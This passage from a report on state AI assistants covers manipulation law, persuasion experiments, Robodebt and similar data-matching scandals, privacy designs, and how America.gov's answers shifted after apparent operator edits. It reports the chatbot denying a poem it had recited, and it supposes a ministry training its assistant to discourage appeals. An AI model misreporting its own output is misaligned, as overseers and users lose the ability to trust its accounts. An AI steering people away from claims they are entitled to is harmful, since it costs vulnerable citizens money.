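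The experimental evidence is mixed. Tailoring, which worries Yeung most, has so far added little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's earlier opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. Those models used the details only to choose arguments. A state assistant that knows someone's health and debts could also choose which forms to fill in for them, and nobody has measured the effect of that.

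Most of the e-book buyers chose the sponsored book even though they got a warning and a label. Disclosure therefore weakens a nudge less than advocates of nudging have often feared. A government loses little influence by telling people it is nudging them, so it has no good excuse for secrecy. For the same reason, telling people does little to protect them.

### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of steering since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age,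 disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and is likely to do significant harm.

Public bodies must also obey these rules. The first draft of the ban covered only intentional distortion, but legislators widened it to include systems that merely have that effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that a system may fall under the ban even if it learned during training to manipulate people and nobody intended it to. Financial loss can count as significant harm, and so can harm to a large number of people.

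For the woman, losing a disability benefit worth thousands of pounds a year could well be significant harm. She's disabled and short of money, so she is in the group Article 5(1)(b) protects. That provision, unlike Article 5(1)(a), doesn't require proof that the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision. But listing a new claim before an appeal is hardly a manipulative technique. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly and places "lawful persuasion" outside them. Leaving out the two-in-three figure while quoting the 4 per cent one comes closer to manipulation. EU judges have held under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, and the Commission tells regulators to take inspiration from that law.

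A government would most likely defend steering its citizens by saying it is for their own good, which is how governments nearly always describe their nudges. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's text could allow manipulation that isn't intended to cause harm, such as manipulation meant to offer a better service.

It is also hard to prove that someone made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, as the law requires, because nobody can tell the 140,000 apart from the millions who wouldn't have applied anyway. The Commission eases this burden by requiring only that an effect be likely, on an objective assessment. In practice a regulator would need the results of a randomised comparison, which the body under investigation is the most likely to have.

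Even if a regulator proved that a public body had broken Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, it might not be able to fine that body, because each member state decides whether fines apply to public bodies. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the EU's own institutions face at most €1.5 million. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), Article 5 gained two more prohibitions on 2 December 2026, and those on manipulation and exploitation did not change. The same reform postponed the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people qualify for benefits, to December 2027. The Act does not govern how Britain, Ukraine or the United States treat their own residents, and those countries' assistants have the most users.

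### Trials, audits and limits on tailoring

The two American nudge units wrote a report on every trial, whatever the result, and kept all the reports in internal registries, which let DellaVigna and Linos count the failures. A government could likewise publish a report on every test of its assistant's wording and announce each test before it starts. But this would miss changes that the government doesn't treat as tests, such as an official editing the system prompt without measuring the effect.

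A permanent comparison group would catch the untested edits as well. The operator would give a random 1 per cent of users the plain official page instead of the assistant's answer, and an independent statistics office would compare how many people in each group went on to apply or appeal. With 10 million users, that 1 per cent is 100,000 people. Because the other group is so large, the comparison could detect a difference of about

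2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0044

or less than half a point, well below the 1.4 points of an average nudge. It would show the good that the assistant does too, which its supporters have so far had to project. The cost is that 100,000 people a year get a slightly worse service, and that the statistics office has to link conversations to claims, which raises privacy questions of its own.

Outside auditors can compare the assistant's answers much more easily than they can measure its effect on people's behaviour. Suppose the assistant mentioned free advisers in 90 per cent of its answers about appeals before an update and in 80 per cent afterwards. About 200 answers from each version are enough to show the change, whereas showing its effect on behaviour takes thousands of people in each group. An auditor with a list of things that a fair answer must mention could run this check every week.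 The auditor would need test accounts with invented personal details, since the assistant may answer a signed-in young man with a job differently from a disabled woman of sixty. Someone would also have to stop the operator from recognising the test accounts. The check would not show whether the change in answers affected what anyone did.

The evidence for banning tailoring to prevent hypernudges is weak. Tailoring accounts for only 0.43 points, a small part of the persuasive effect measured so far. A ban could also make answers worse, because an assistant has to use a person's circumstances to answer properly. The pensioner who asked GOV.UK Chat about the winter fuel payment got a bad answer because it knew too little about his other income. A workable rule would let the assistant use someone's earnings, age or disability to decide which rules apply to them, but not their fears, moods or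 past behaviour to decide how to present its answers.

Training can also make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot always send the best one. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, but it also made such models slightly less accurate. A ministry could do the same without ever mentioning persuasion, simply by training its assistant to prefer replies after which people didn't phone, complain or appeal. Busy departments already judge their service by these measures. Some of those people would have got what they needed and others would have given up, but the training would reward both outcomes equally. A short rule could ban training on whether people claim or appeal, and an auditor with access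 to the training records could check compliance.

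## What the state learns from the conversation

When the woman with the refused disability claim asks the assistant whether to appeal, whoever runs it can see that she hasn't made up her mind and doesn't know how often appeals succeed. The state already had her diagnosis, her income and the reasons for the refusal. The new information would help an operator that wanted to talk her out of appealing.

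Governments have always known more than the people they deal with, and a state assistant adds to this advantage. The state knows about a person from its records, and now also from the questions she asks. It knows the rules, including unpublished details such as how often declarations are checked. It also knows the assistant's instructions, so it can tell whether the assistant left out a detail by mistake or because it was instructed to.

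These kinds of knowledge are more useful in combination. Suppose a carer asks, "I lose my benefit if I earn a pound over the limit, don't I?" The operator can tell from her question that she hasn't heard that half of her pension contributions don't count towards the limit. It knows about that exception, can see from payroll records that it would help her, and has decided whether the assistant should mention exceptions that nobody asks about. If the assistant simply answers yes, she loses money and has no way to notice.

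Until now, only the citizen knew what she was thinking of doing, which gave her one advantage over the state. An assistant that people confide in reduces that advantage.

### Why questions reveal more than forms

A government form collects legally required facts from someone who has already decided to apply. People ask questions much earlier, such as how long they can stay abroad before a benefit stops, whether their landlord will find out who reported the damp, or what happens to their visa if they leave their husband. No register contains this information, because the people asking haven't acted yet and often never will.

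Questions are also much harder to interpret than forms. A form has a name and a signature, but someone asking about undeclared earnings may be asking on a brother's behalf, checking a rumour or writing a novel.

Assistants also encourage people to say more. America.gov invites users to be specific "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", as Scribner noted. That is good advice, as GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel mistake showed, but the details that improve the answers also let the operator learn more about the user.

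People may hold back less with a machine than with a clerk. In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was. They felt safer because they thought nobody was watching. If officials can read the log later, people no longer have that reason to feel safe, but they may still feel relaxed when typing to a machine.

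### A suspicious question

Suppose 2 per cent of people on a benefit have income they haven't declared. Of these, 20 per cent ask the assistant what happens if someone didn't declare income. Of everyone else, 1 per cent ask the same thing. Among 100,000 claimants:

| | Asked | Didn't ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared income | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Nothing undeclared | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
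| Total | 1,380 | 98,620 | 100,000 |

The chance that someone who asked has undeclared income is

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.29

so a department that treated the question as a confession would be wrong about 71 per cent of the people it accused. People with undeclared income are twenty times as likely to ask, but there are 49 times as many people without it.

A fraud investigator would read the same figures differently, because checking the claimants who asked finds undeclared income in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for random checks. The 980 innocent people lose little if a check is just a comparison with payroll data that they never hear about, but they lose a lot if it means a suspended payment and a demand for documents.

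The signal also weakens once people learn about it. If only 2 per cent of those with undeclared income still dared to ask, they would make up 40 of 1,020 askers, or 4 per cent. The rest would be innocent people who didn't know about it. Some of the 400 probably asked because they were considering declaring their income.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when a government acts on a weak inference on a large scale. The scheme compared the income that claimants declared each fortnight to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with the pay that employers reported each year to the tax office. It involved no AI assistant or conversations. Centrelink had made this comparison for years, but its staff investigated discrepancies and could get payslips from the employer, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, software did most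 of this work, and the number rose to as many as 20,000 a week.

The software's mistake was averaging. Suppose a student earns A$1,800 a fortnight for half the year, A$23,400 in all. Then he loses the job and claims A$550 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the first A$100 of income each fortnight doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. He earned nothing while on benefit, so he received exactly the right amount. The scheme spread his wages over the whole year:

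23,400 / 26 = 900 a fortnight

(900 − 100) × 0.5 = 400 "overpaid" each fortnight

400 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$5,200

He now owed A$5,200 that he had never been overpaid, often with a 10 per cent recovery fee on top.

He could clear himself by entering his real fortnightly earnings online, which meant finding payslips that might be six years old, perhaps from a café that had since closed. Centrelink had the legal power to ask his employer or bank for the records, but now left this to him. If he didn't answer, or never received the letter because he had moved, Centrelink kept the averaged figure. The agency used debt collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

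Officials didn't tell claimants everything they knew about the law. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law probably didn't allow averaging, and the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have made the question public, but the department didn't file one. It kept sending letters for two more years to people who couldn't know that others had won.

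The government did not concede until November 2019, in a federal court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and cancelled the debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

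Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. She had heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts. Her 57 recommendations included a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

In 2017 a blogger, Andie Fox, wrote about her treatment by Centrelink, and the department gave a journalist details from her file to rebut her. The privacy regulator later decided that the law permitted this. The commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme.

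An assistant could have made such a scheme better or worse. Thousands of people would have typed some version of "I have a debt letter from 2011 and no payslips", and an attentive operator would have known within a week that something was wrong. A less scrupulous department would have learned from the same log which people couldn't defend themselves.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with its false fraud accusations, also grew out of ordinary records. The tax authority used nationality as one of the signs of fraud risk and could demand back a whole year's childcare benefits over a small error. It also kept a blacklist of more than 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, most of whom did not know they were on it. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality and the blacklist illegal, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the first and €3.7 million for the second,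 so one part of the state paid another.

### Joining up American records

Since 2025 the United States has debated how far agencies may combine their records. The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025) directed agencies to give officials the president designates full access to unclassified records, and to share those records with one another. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud.

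Most of the disputes concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led. A judge restricted its access to Social Security records in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction that June while the case went on. Bracken (2026), in *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*, reports that in January 2026 the Social Security Administration told two Democratic senators that its data was secure. Days later it admitted in court that DOGE staff had handled personal data in breach of a court order. One staff member had sent an encrypted file, thought to hold the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, to DOGE associates outside the agency. By July the agency still couldn't determine what the file contained.

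A whistleblower alleged in June 2026 that DOGE had planned to add 2.7 million people to the Social Security Administration's list of the dead to trigger immigration enforcement. The allegation is unproven, but in April 2025 American newspapers reported that the agency had listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead. Banks and employers check that list, so a living person on it can lose her job and her bank account.

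The tax records case most closely resembles what a state assistant could do. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns and assured them that it kept the returns confidential. In August 2025 it gave the immigration enforcement agency the addresses of about 47,000 people who had believed that assurance. A federal judge ruled in November that this was probably illegal and blocked further sharing, but the agency already had the addresses.

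In September 2026, Democratic lawmakers urged a consumer product agency to halt its public health modernization project, which they described as part of a "broader pattern" of seeking Americans' private data (Robles, 2026, *Democrats urge consumer product agency halt public health modernization project*).

The America.gov order rules out "a centralized Federal system of records". Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a system of records is one from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier, so a log of questions sorted by date or topic isn't one, even if it is full of names.

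### What three assistants keep

| | America.gov | GOV.UK Chat | Diia.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | none for questions | required | required |
| Conversations | not saved | saved, linked to the user's sign-in | handled within Diia's "secure perimeter" |
| Kept for | – | 12 months | no period announced at the phone launch |
| Model supplier | Google, xAI | Anthropic, without access to the data | Google, general model not fed personal data |

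America.gov's terms look the most private. Its privacy page rules out web tracking and saved conversations, according to Bureaucracy Times, which relies on a Nextgov report. But *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site answers questions using Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and Google's Gemini. Model suppliers commonly keep business customers' requests for some weeks to detect abuse, unless the contract forbids it, so the contracts for these two models matter as much as the privacy page.

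The promise will also be harder to keep once people sign in to file forms. Bureaucracy Times points out that the order doesn't address the logs Login.gov will create. A list of which agencies a person signed in to, and when, would reveal a good deal about them even without the conversations themselves.

According to the October 2025 privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a code links everything a signed-in user asks. Users can clear the history on their phones, but the government's servers keep it for 12 months. The model runs in accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, so Anthropic, the model's developer, doesn't see the questions. The assistant can't see what people have told other government services, such as in a passport application. Those services have their own privacy notices and are legally responsible for their own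 data.

Under the most important clause, DSIT will share data when the law requires it. The notice gives a court order as an example, then adds "or to prevent fraud or other crime". That phrase could be another example of what the law might require, or it could be a separate reason to share, in which case a benefits investigator could simply ask for the data. Someone deciding whether to type the question about undeclared income would want to know which is meant, and DSIT could clarify this in one more sentence.

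The ambiguity is already causing confusion. Freelance Informer's guide *Self-employed* warned readers after the 2026 launch that other departments could receive the data to monitor for malicious use. The October notice mentions such monitoring but doesn't describe sharing data with other departments for that purpose.

Ukraine has published the least. *Diia.AI on smartphones*, an announcement by EGAP, a Swiss-funded programme that supports the project, says personal data doesn't enter the general Gemini model. That assurance rules out training Google's public model on the data, but it doesn't cover how long anyone keeps conversations or which officials can read them. These gaps matter more in a country at war, where the state has strong reasons to look for draft evaders and collaborators.

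Asking a commercial chatbot is no safer. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* examines the privacy policies of leading American developers and discusses the use of chats to train models and the risks of keeping them indefinitely. Twelve months on a government server is short by comparison, although a chatbot company, unlike the government, can't stop anyone's benefits.

### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

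The best-known evidence that surveillance discourages lawful reading comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. The legal scholar Jon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that they fell suddenly by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Reading the articles was legal throughout, so people were apparently trying not to look suspicious. The size of the effect is uncertain because interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

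Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as both personally sensitive and likely to interest a government. Part of the fall was in health terms, and people who don't look up a symptom may see a doctor too late.

Research on benefits is closer to the case of a state assistant. Between 2008 and 2013 the United States introduced a programme, county by county, that checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that Hispanic citizens then became less likely to claim food stamps, although they could not be deported. They may have feared exposing relatives. In a survey by the Urban Institute, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided public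 benefits in 2018 for fear of losing the chance of a green card.

All this evidence concerns terrorism or deportation, and most people asking how to renew a passport have nothing to fear. The effect is probably small overall but large for a few kinds of question, such as those about debts, visas, violent partners and undeclared income. Good advice also helps most with those questions. But millions of people tell commercial chatbots their secrets without reading the privacy policy, so many will confide in a state assistant whatever its terms are. They run a different risk, because they may reveal things to the state without expecting anyone to be watching.

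A government could test whether requiring a login deters people from asking its assistant about sensitive subjects. It could offer a random half of users a mode without login, tell them clearly that it is anonymous, and compare how many in each half ask about those subjects.

### What joined records are good for

Most people dislike giving the state the same information repeatedly, and they resent paying for fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that it overpaid about £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, around 3 per cent of what it spent. With temporary access to Social Security's full list of the dead, the US Treasury stopped or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments in five months. The Social Security Administration also put living immigrants on that list, so a file that helps prevent improper payments can also be used against people.

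Supporters of joined records can also argue that Robodebt needed better data. If the agency had seen people's fortnightly wages, it would have had no reason to estimate them by averaging annual income. Australian employers now report pay each payday. British employers have done so for over a decade, and Universal Credit adjusts to their reports automatically, so claimants don't have to remember to declare ordinary wages.

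The state can have the data and still fail to act on it, as happened with Carer's Allowance. A carer who earns slightly over the limit loses the whole week's benefit. The department that runs the benefit has software that spots this in payroll records, but for years its staff followed up only about half of the alerts. Some carers kept working, unaware of the problem, and then received bills for thousands of pounds. An independent review by Liz Sayce in November 2025 also found that the department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings had been wrong, and the government expected about 26,000 carers to owe less or nothing as a result.

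The department knew that carers were running up debts and didn't tell them. A state assistant with access to the same payroll data could have messaged each of them in the first week. If joined records are worth their risks to citizens, it is mostly because they let the state tell people what it knows while they can still act on it.

### Limits on use

Purpose limitation is the rule that data gathered for one purpose may not be freely used for another. Its most influential statement came in a 1983 ruling on the census by Germany's constitutional court. The court reasoned that people who can't tell what the state has recorded about them may stop exercising their rights so as not to draw attention. It allowed the census but struck down a provision that let local authorities use the answers to correct their residence registers. The principle is now part of European law. In the *Bara* case of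 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Romanian authorities that had passed people's income data from the tax office to the health insurance fund without telling them.

The state writes the exceptions to this principle, which weakens it. European data protection law lets legislators restrict the principle for purposes that include tax and social security. The American Privacy Act lets an agency share records for a "routine use" that the agency itself has defined and published. Courts can intervene, but they usually do so after the data has been shared, as in the IRS case.

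A second kind of rule limits what an agency may do with a match. Under a 1988 American law, an agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing computer records generally can't cut someone's benefit until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and given them a chance to contest it. That rule would have stopped most Robodebt letters. Applied to AI assistants, it would mean that a citizen's question could never count as evidence by itself.

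A barrier between advice and enforcement goes further. American aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The regulator has committed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty. The scheme has collected around two million reports, most of which pilots would not have made directly to the regulator.

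A state assistant could work similarly. A body with no enforcement role would run it, and the law would bar benefits, tax and immigration investigators from obtaining conversations without a judge's warrant, available only for a short list of serious crimes. The assistant could read someone's payroll record to answer her question, but the office that holds the record would receive nothing she typed, other than any form she filed.

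The assistant can refuse to help someone plan a fraud, and the rules on undeclared income are public anyway, which weakens the objection that a barrier lets fraudsters get free advice from the state. The harder problem is that a future government could abolish the barrier and read the archive, and only deleting the records protects against that.

### Anonymous questions and visible lookups

If people can use the assistant without identifying themselves, there is much less to protect. GOV.UK Chat could do without its login, which mainly lets people continue earlier conversations and lets the operator track use. But people can still be identified without their names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a birth date, sex and postal code were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans, and a later estimate was 63 per cent. People who follow America.gov's advice to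 give their dates, state and circumstances may supply most of that information. The site could also link earlier questions to a name when the person signs in to file a form, unless it starts a new session.

If the government protects anonymity by saving nothing, it can't find and compensate people to whom its assistant gave a wrong answer, and they can't prove what they read. One way around this is for the user's phone to pick a long random number *r* and for the server to store the conversation under the number's fingerprint, H(*r*), with no name attached. In a later dispute, the user reveals *r* so that the server can confirm the conversation is genuine. When staff discover a wrong answer, they publish the fingerprints of the conversations that contained it, and each phone checks the list for its own. Some contact-tracing apps warned people in a similar way during the pandemic. What people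 wrote could still identify them, so the stored text would need filtering and an early deletion date. Users who lost their phones would also be unable to prove what the assistant told them.

Estonia lets people see who has looked at their data. Its data tracker, on the state portal, lists which public bodies requested a person's records through the data exchange layer, when and for what purpose. Patients can also see who opened their medical file. An official who looks up an ex-wife leaves a trace that she can find, and the data protection inspectorate can punish the official. This narrows the state's informational advantage, because citizens can find out when and why it looks at their records.

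The tracker works only for lookups that it logs and that people check. Each public body had to connect its own registries, and some didn't. In 2025 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, objected that several authorities had been looking up people's bank accounts through a system built for seizing debtors' money. The authorities had no clear legal basis for this, and the account holders didn't know.

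For conversations, the log would also have to record bulk searches. An analyst who searches a million chats for the phrase "didn't declare" hasn't opened anybody's file, so a tracker that lists only lookups by name wouldn't record the search. The rule would have to count the search as an access to every conversation it returned. In the example above, 1,380 people would find the same entry on the same day. A department that expected 980 innocent people to write in and ask why would be more reluctant to run the search. But even a complete access log covers only what the state knows about a person, so it wouldn't show her that somebody had edited the assistant's instructions that morning.

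## Who controls the answers: the first days of America.gov

Citizens can't see when someone edits an assistant's instructions, so they have to infer edits from its answers. Journalists tried this with America.gov in its first two days. They documented several sudden changes in its answers but couldn't establish what caused them.

### From Tuesday morning to Wednesday afternoon

Trump unveiled the site in Washington on the morning of Tuesday 29 September 2026, and reporters soon asked it about claims he often makes. When one asked who had won the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that Joe Biden had, and cited the National Archives' tally of 306 electoral votes to 232 (Katz, 2026, *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*). It told Associated Press (AP) reporters that official sources don't show that fraud changed the 2020 result, that the constitution bars anyone from winning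 a third presidential election, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions (ABC News, 2026, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*).

Judd Legum, who writes the newsletter Popular Information, asked the chatbot about Trump's claim that grocery prices had "come way down". According to Legum (2026), *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, it replied that official prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025", with government data showing a rise. Trump had also claimed that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden, and the chatbot cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023. That figure covers one year and one type of bankruptcy, so it doesn't quite disprove the claim, although a total in the tens of thousands would be hard to reconcile with it.

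The refusals began by noon, while Trump was still speaking. When AP asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when AP asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him. The chatbot refused to answer Legum's grocery question that afternoon, but by the evening it was answering such questions again.

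CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked the White House about the contradictions. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), an unnamed official replied that updates would continue and that the administration had "been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election".

On Wednesday morning the chatbot gave different answers about who won the 2020 election. At about 9:15, Avery Lotz of the news site Axios asked it who had won. It replied that it covered only government services and official information, and added, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." Lotz's *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026) reports that an Axios editor in New Jersey also got refusals, a reporter in Arkansas was told that Biden had won, and in Florida two wordings of the question got different responses.

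The news agency AFP repeated a question about election fraud that the chatbot had answered the day before, and this time the chatbot refused to answer. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the same day it still told AFP that official data did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden. By the time Axios published its story, at 4:47 that afternoon, Lotz was getting Tuesday morning's answers again. The White House told Axios only that updates would continue, to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources".

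### Five possible causes

Fortune's headline on the AP story, Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the story doesn't establish who changed anything. Tech Times UK's *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims* (2026) claims, without evidence, that the system altered its own code in real time.

An edit to the system prompt or a filter is still the most natural explanation for what happened at midday on Tuesday. The system answered six of the awkward questions described above that morning, then refused three from AP. If every question had been equally likely to be refused, the chance of all three refusals coming last would have been 1 in 84. This calculation is rough, since nobody logged every question and the three refused questions may have been more political than the six answered ones.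 A single edit can't explain why New Jersey and Arkansas got different answers on Wednesday, unless the operator was releasing it to some servers before others. Explaining the whole sequence would take several edits, which might happen if staff were hurriedly adjusting an overly broad filter.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel office, suggested that chance could explain some of the variation. A question about a disputed election may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so the same model could answer it one minute and refuse it the next, "purely probabilistically". This would explain Wednesday morning's mix of answers and refusals, but it fits Tuesday's run of answers and then refusals much less well.

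Nesting also pointed out that the site's two models, Gemini and Grok, may handle such questions differently, and there is some evidence that they do. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Gemini repeatedly refused to take part, and Grok was the only one whose answers shifted noticeably with Washington politics. But the quizzes asked for opinions, and "who won?" has a factual answer. If the site had been sending half its questions to a model that always refused them, the chance of getting six answers out of six on Tuesday morning would have been (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. So the two models could explain what happened on Tuesday only if the operator changed how it divided questions between them, which would also be an edit.

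America.gov warns that it may cache answers for up to two hours. Someone in Arkansas could therefore have received an answer stored before a change while someone in New Jersey got a fresh refusal. Caching can make a change reach users at different times, but it can't cause the change, because a cache only repeats what the system has already written. It also can't explain a delay of more than two hours, and Lotz's refusals and the return of the answers were up to seven and a half hours apart.

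The wording of the question mattered in Florida, but it can't be the main cause, because AFP got opposite results when it asked the same question on consecutive days. Asking for official sources didn't reliably help either. Lotz still got a refusal when she asked what official government documents said about 6 January 2021.

Most likely, the operator changed something around midday on Tuesday, and caching, chance or the two models made the effect uneven. The reason for the change is much less clear from the observations. At least three rules would have produced a refusal to say who won in 2020: answer only questions about services, avoid elections, or don't contradict the president. The answer AFP received about inflation on Wednesday counts against the third, since it contradicted Trump on a subject he raises often. Tuesday's refusal to answer a question about groceries suggests that the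 rule in force that afternoon covered more than elections. Limiting the site to services would be an ordinary product decision that many operators make before launch.

Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that chance might be responsible, but that the guardrails could also be making the answers "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants". Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the system prompt, the filter rules and a record of when each changed. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately answer Axios's questions about them.

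The chatbot told Axios that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions", and its accounts of its own behaviour are poor evidence. Stan reported that when users typed "play Minecraft", it recited a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the video game, with the player as a "constituent". It then denied having done so, according to Dent (2026), in *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*. The site's makers appear to have planted the poem, which would mean that they can attach a prepared reply to a particular phrase.

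### Where a government can intervene

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, judged that on its first day America.gov "generally provided evidence-based answers backed by government records", even when those answers contradicted the president. The chatbot answered correctly about the election because the National Archives page was correct. A government that wanted a different answer could change that page, the assistant's instructions or several parts of the system between them.

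| Layer | Who can change it | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Official pages | the agency that publishes them | a missing or rewritten page, if someone saved the old one |
| List of sources searched | the assistant's operator | a site that no longer appears under answers |
| Choice of model | the operator, by contract | a new style on every subject |
| Training data | the model's developer, and anyone who publishes a great deal of text | almost nothing |
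| System prompt | the operator | many answers changing at once |
| Filters and stored answers | the operator | refusals on one subject, or identical wording |

Changing the sources is the slowest way to control the answers, but the assistant still looks honest because it quotes official pages accurately. In early 2025 federal agencies took down more than 8,000 web pages, many of them on public health. That December the Environmental Protection Agency removed fossil fuels from its page on the causes of climate change. America.gov still attributed recent warming to burning fossil fuels, presumably because it drew on other agencies' pages. It has some 29,000 sources, so rewriting one page may not be enough to change its answers.

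Some facts, though, have only one official source. The grocery answer depended on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head Trump fired in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. There is no sign that anyone has altered the bureau's price data since, but an assistant that relies on official sources would repeat altered figures as if they were accurate.

Changing the system prompt or the filters is much quicker than retraining the model. In August 2024, the top election officials of five American states complained that Grok was giving voters false information about ballot deadlines. X, which offered the chatbot, responded without retraining the model by having Grok direct people to Vote.gov before listing answers to election questions, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*. The same kind of change could just as easily remove accurate information.

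Users can occasionally see a chatbot's answers being filtered. In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it begin answers on sensitive political subjects and then replace them with a refusal, evidently because separate software had deleted what the model wrote. America.gov's users saw only the finished reply.

### State media in the training data

Training data is the hardest layer to inspect, and a government can influence it without access to the model. Developers train models on text from the web, so if a state controls much of what appears in a language, its version of events will make up much of what a model learns in that language.

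In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed the effect with word vectors, a simple kind of model that represents words as lists of numbers. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that operates under government censorship, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, which the government blocks. Words such as "democracy" lay closer to negative words in the Baidu Baike vectors than in the Wikipedia vectors. Programs built on the two sets also rated the same news headlines differently.

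Hannah Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues extended this to large language models in 2025. They found a lot of text from Chinese state media in a public collection that developers use for training. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from that text, which suggests they had trained on it too. To separate the effect of propaganda from differences of language and culture, the researchers gave an open model extra training on state media, and it then answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions asked in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

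The extra-training experiment provides the strongest evidence because the researchers changed only one thing. The comparison between languages is weaker because Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides censorship. The study also did not test an assistant that uses retrieval, which should reduce the influence of the training data.

It may not remove that influence altogether. Tech Times UK describes a screenshot in which America.gov calls Trump a "former president", although he had returned to office 20 months earlier. The chatbot may have drawn this from an old official page or from its model's older training data, and outsiders can't tell which. Training data is a slow and unpromising way for an American government to shape answers, because so much English text comes from elsewhere. A government whose language has few other publishers would have more influence, whether or not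 it intended any.

### A test that would tell the causes apart

The reporters were asking different questions in different places at times they mostly didn't record. A planned test would send identical questions from many places at fixed times. Suppose testers in ten cities each ask 20 questions six times over, and repeat the round every two and a quarter hours, so that no cached answer survives from one round to the next. Each question then gets 60 answers a round. That is enough to detect a rise in refusals from 10 to 30 per cent, since the number needed on each side of the change is about

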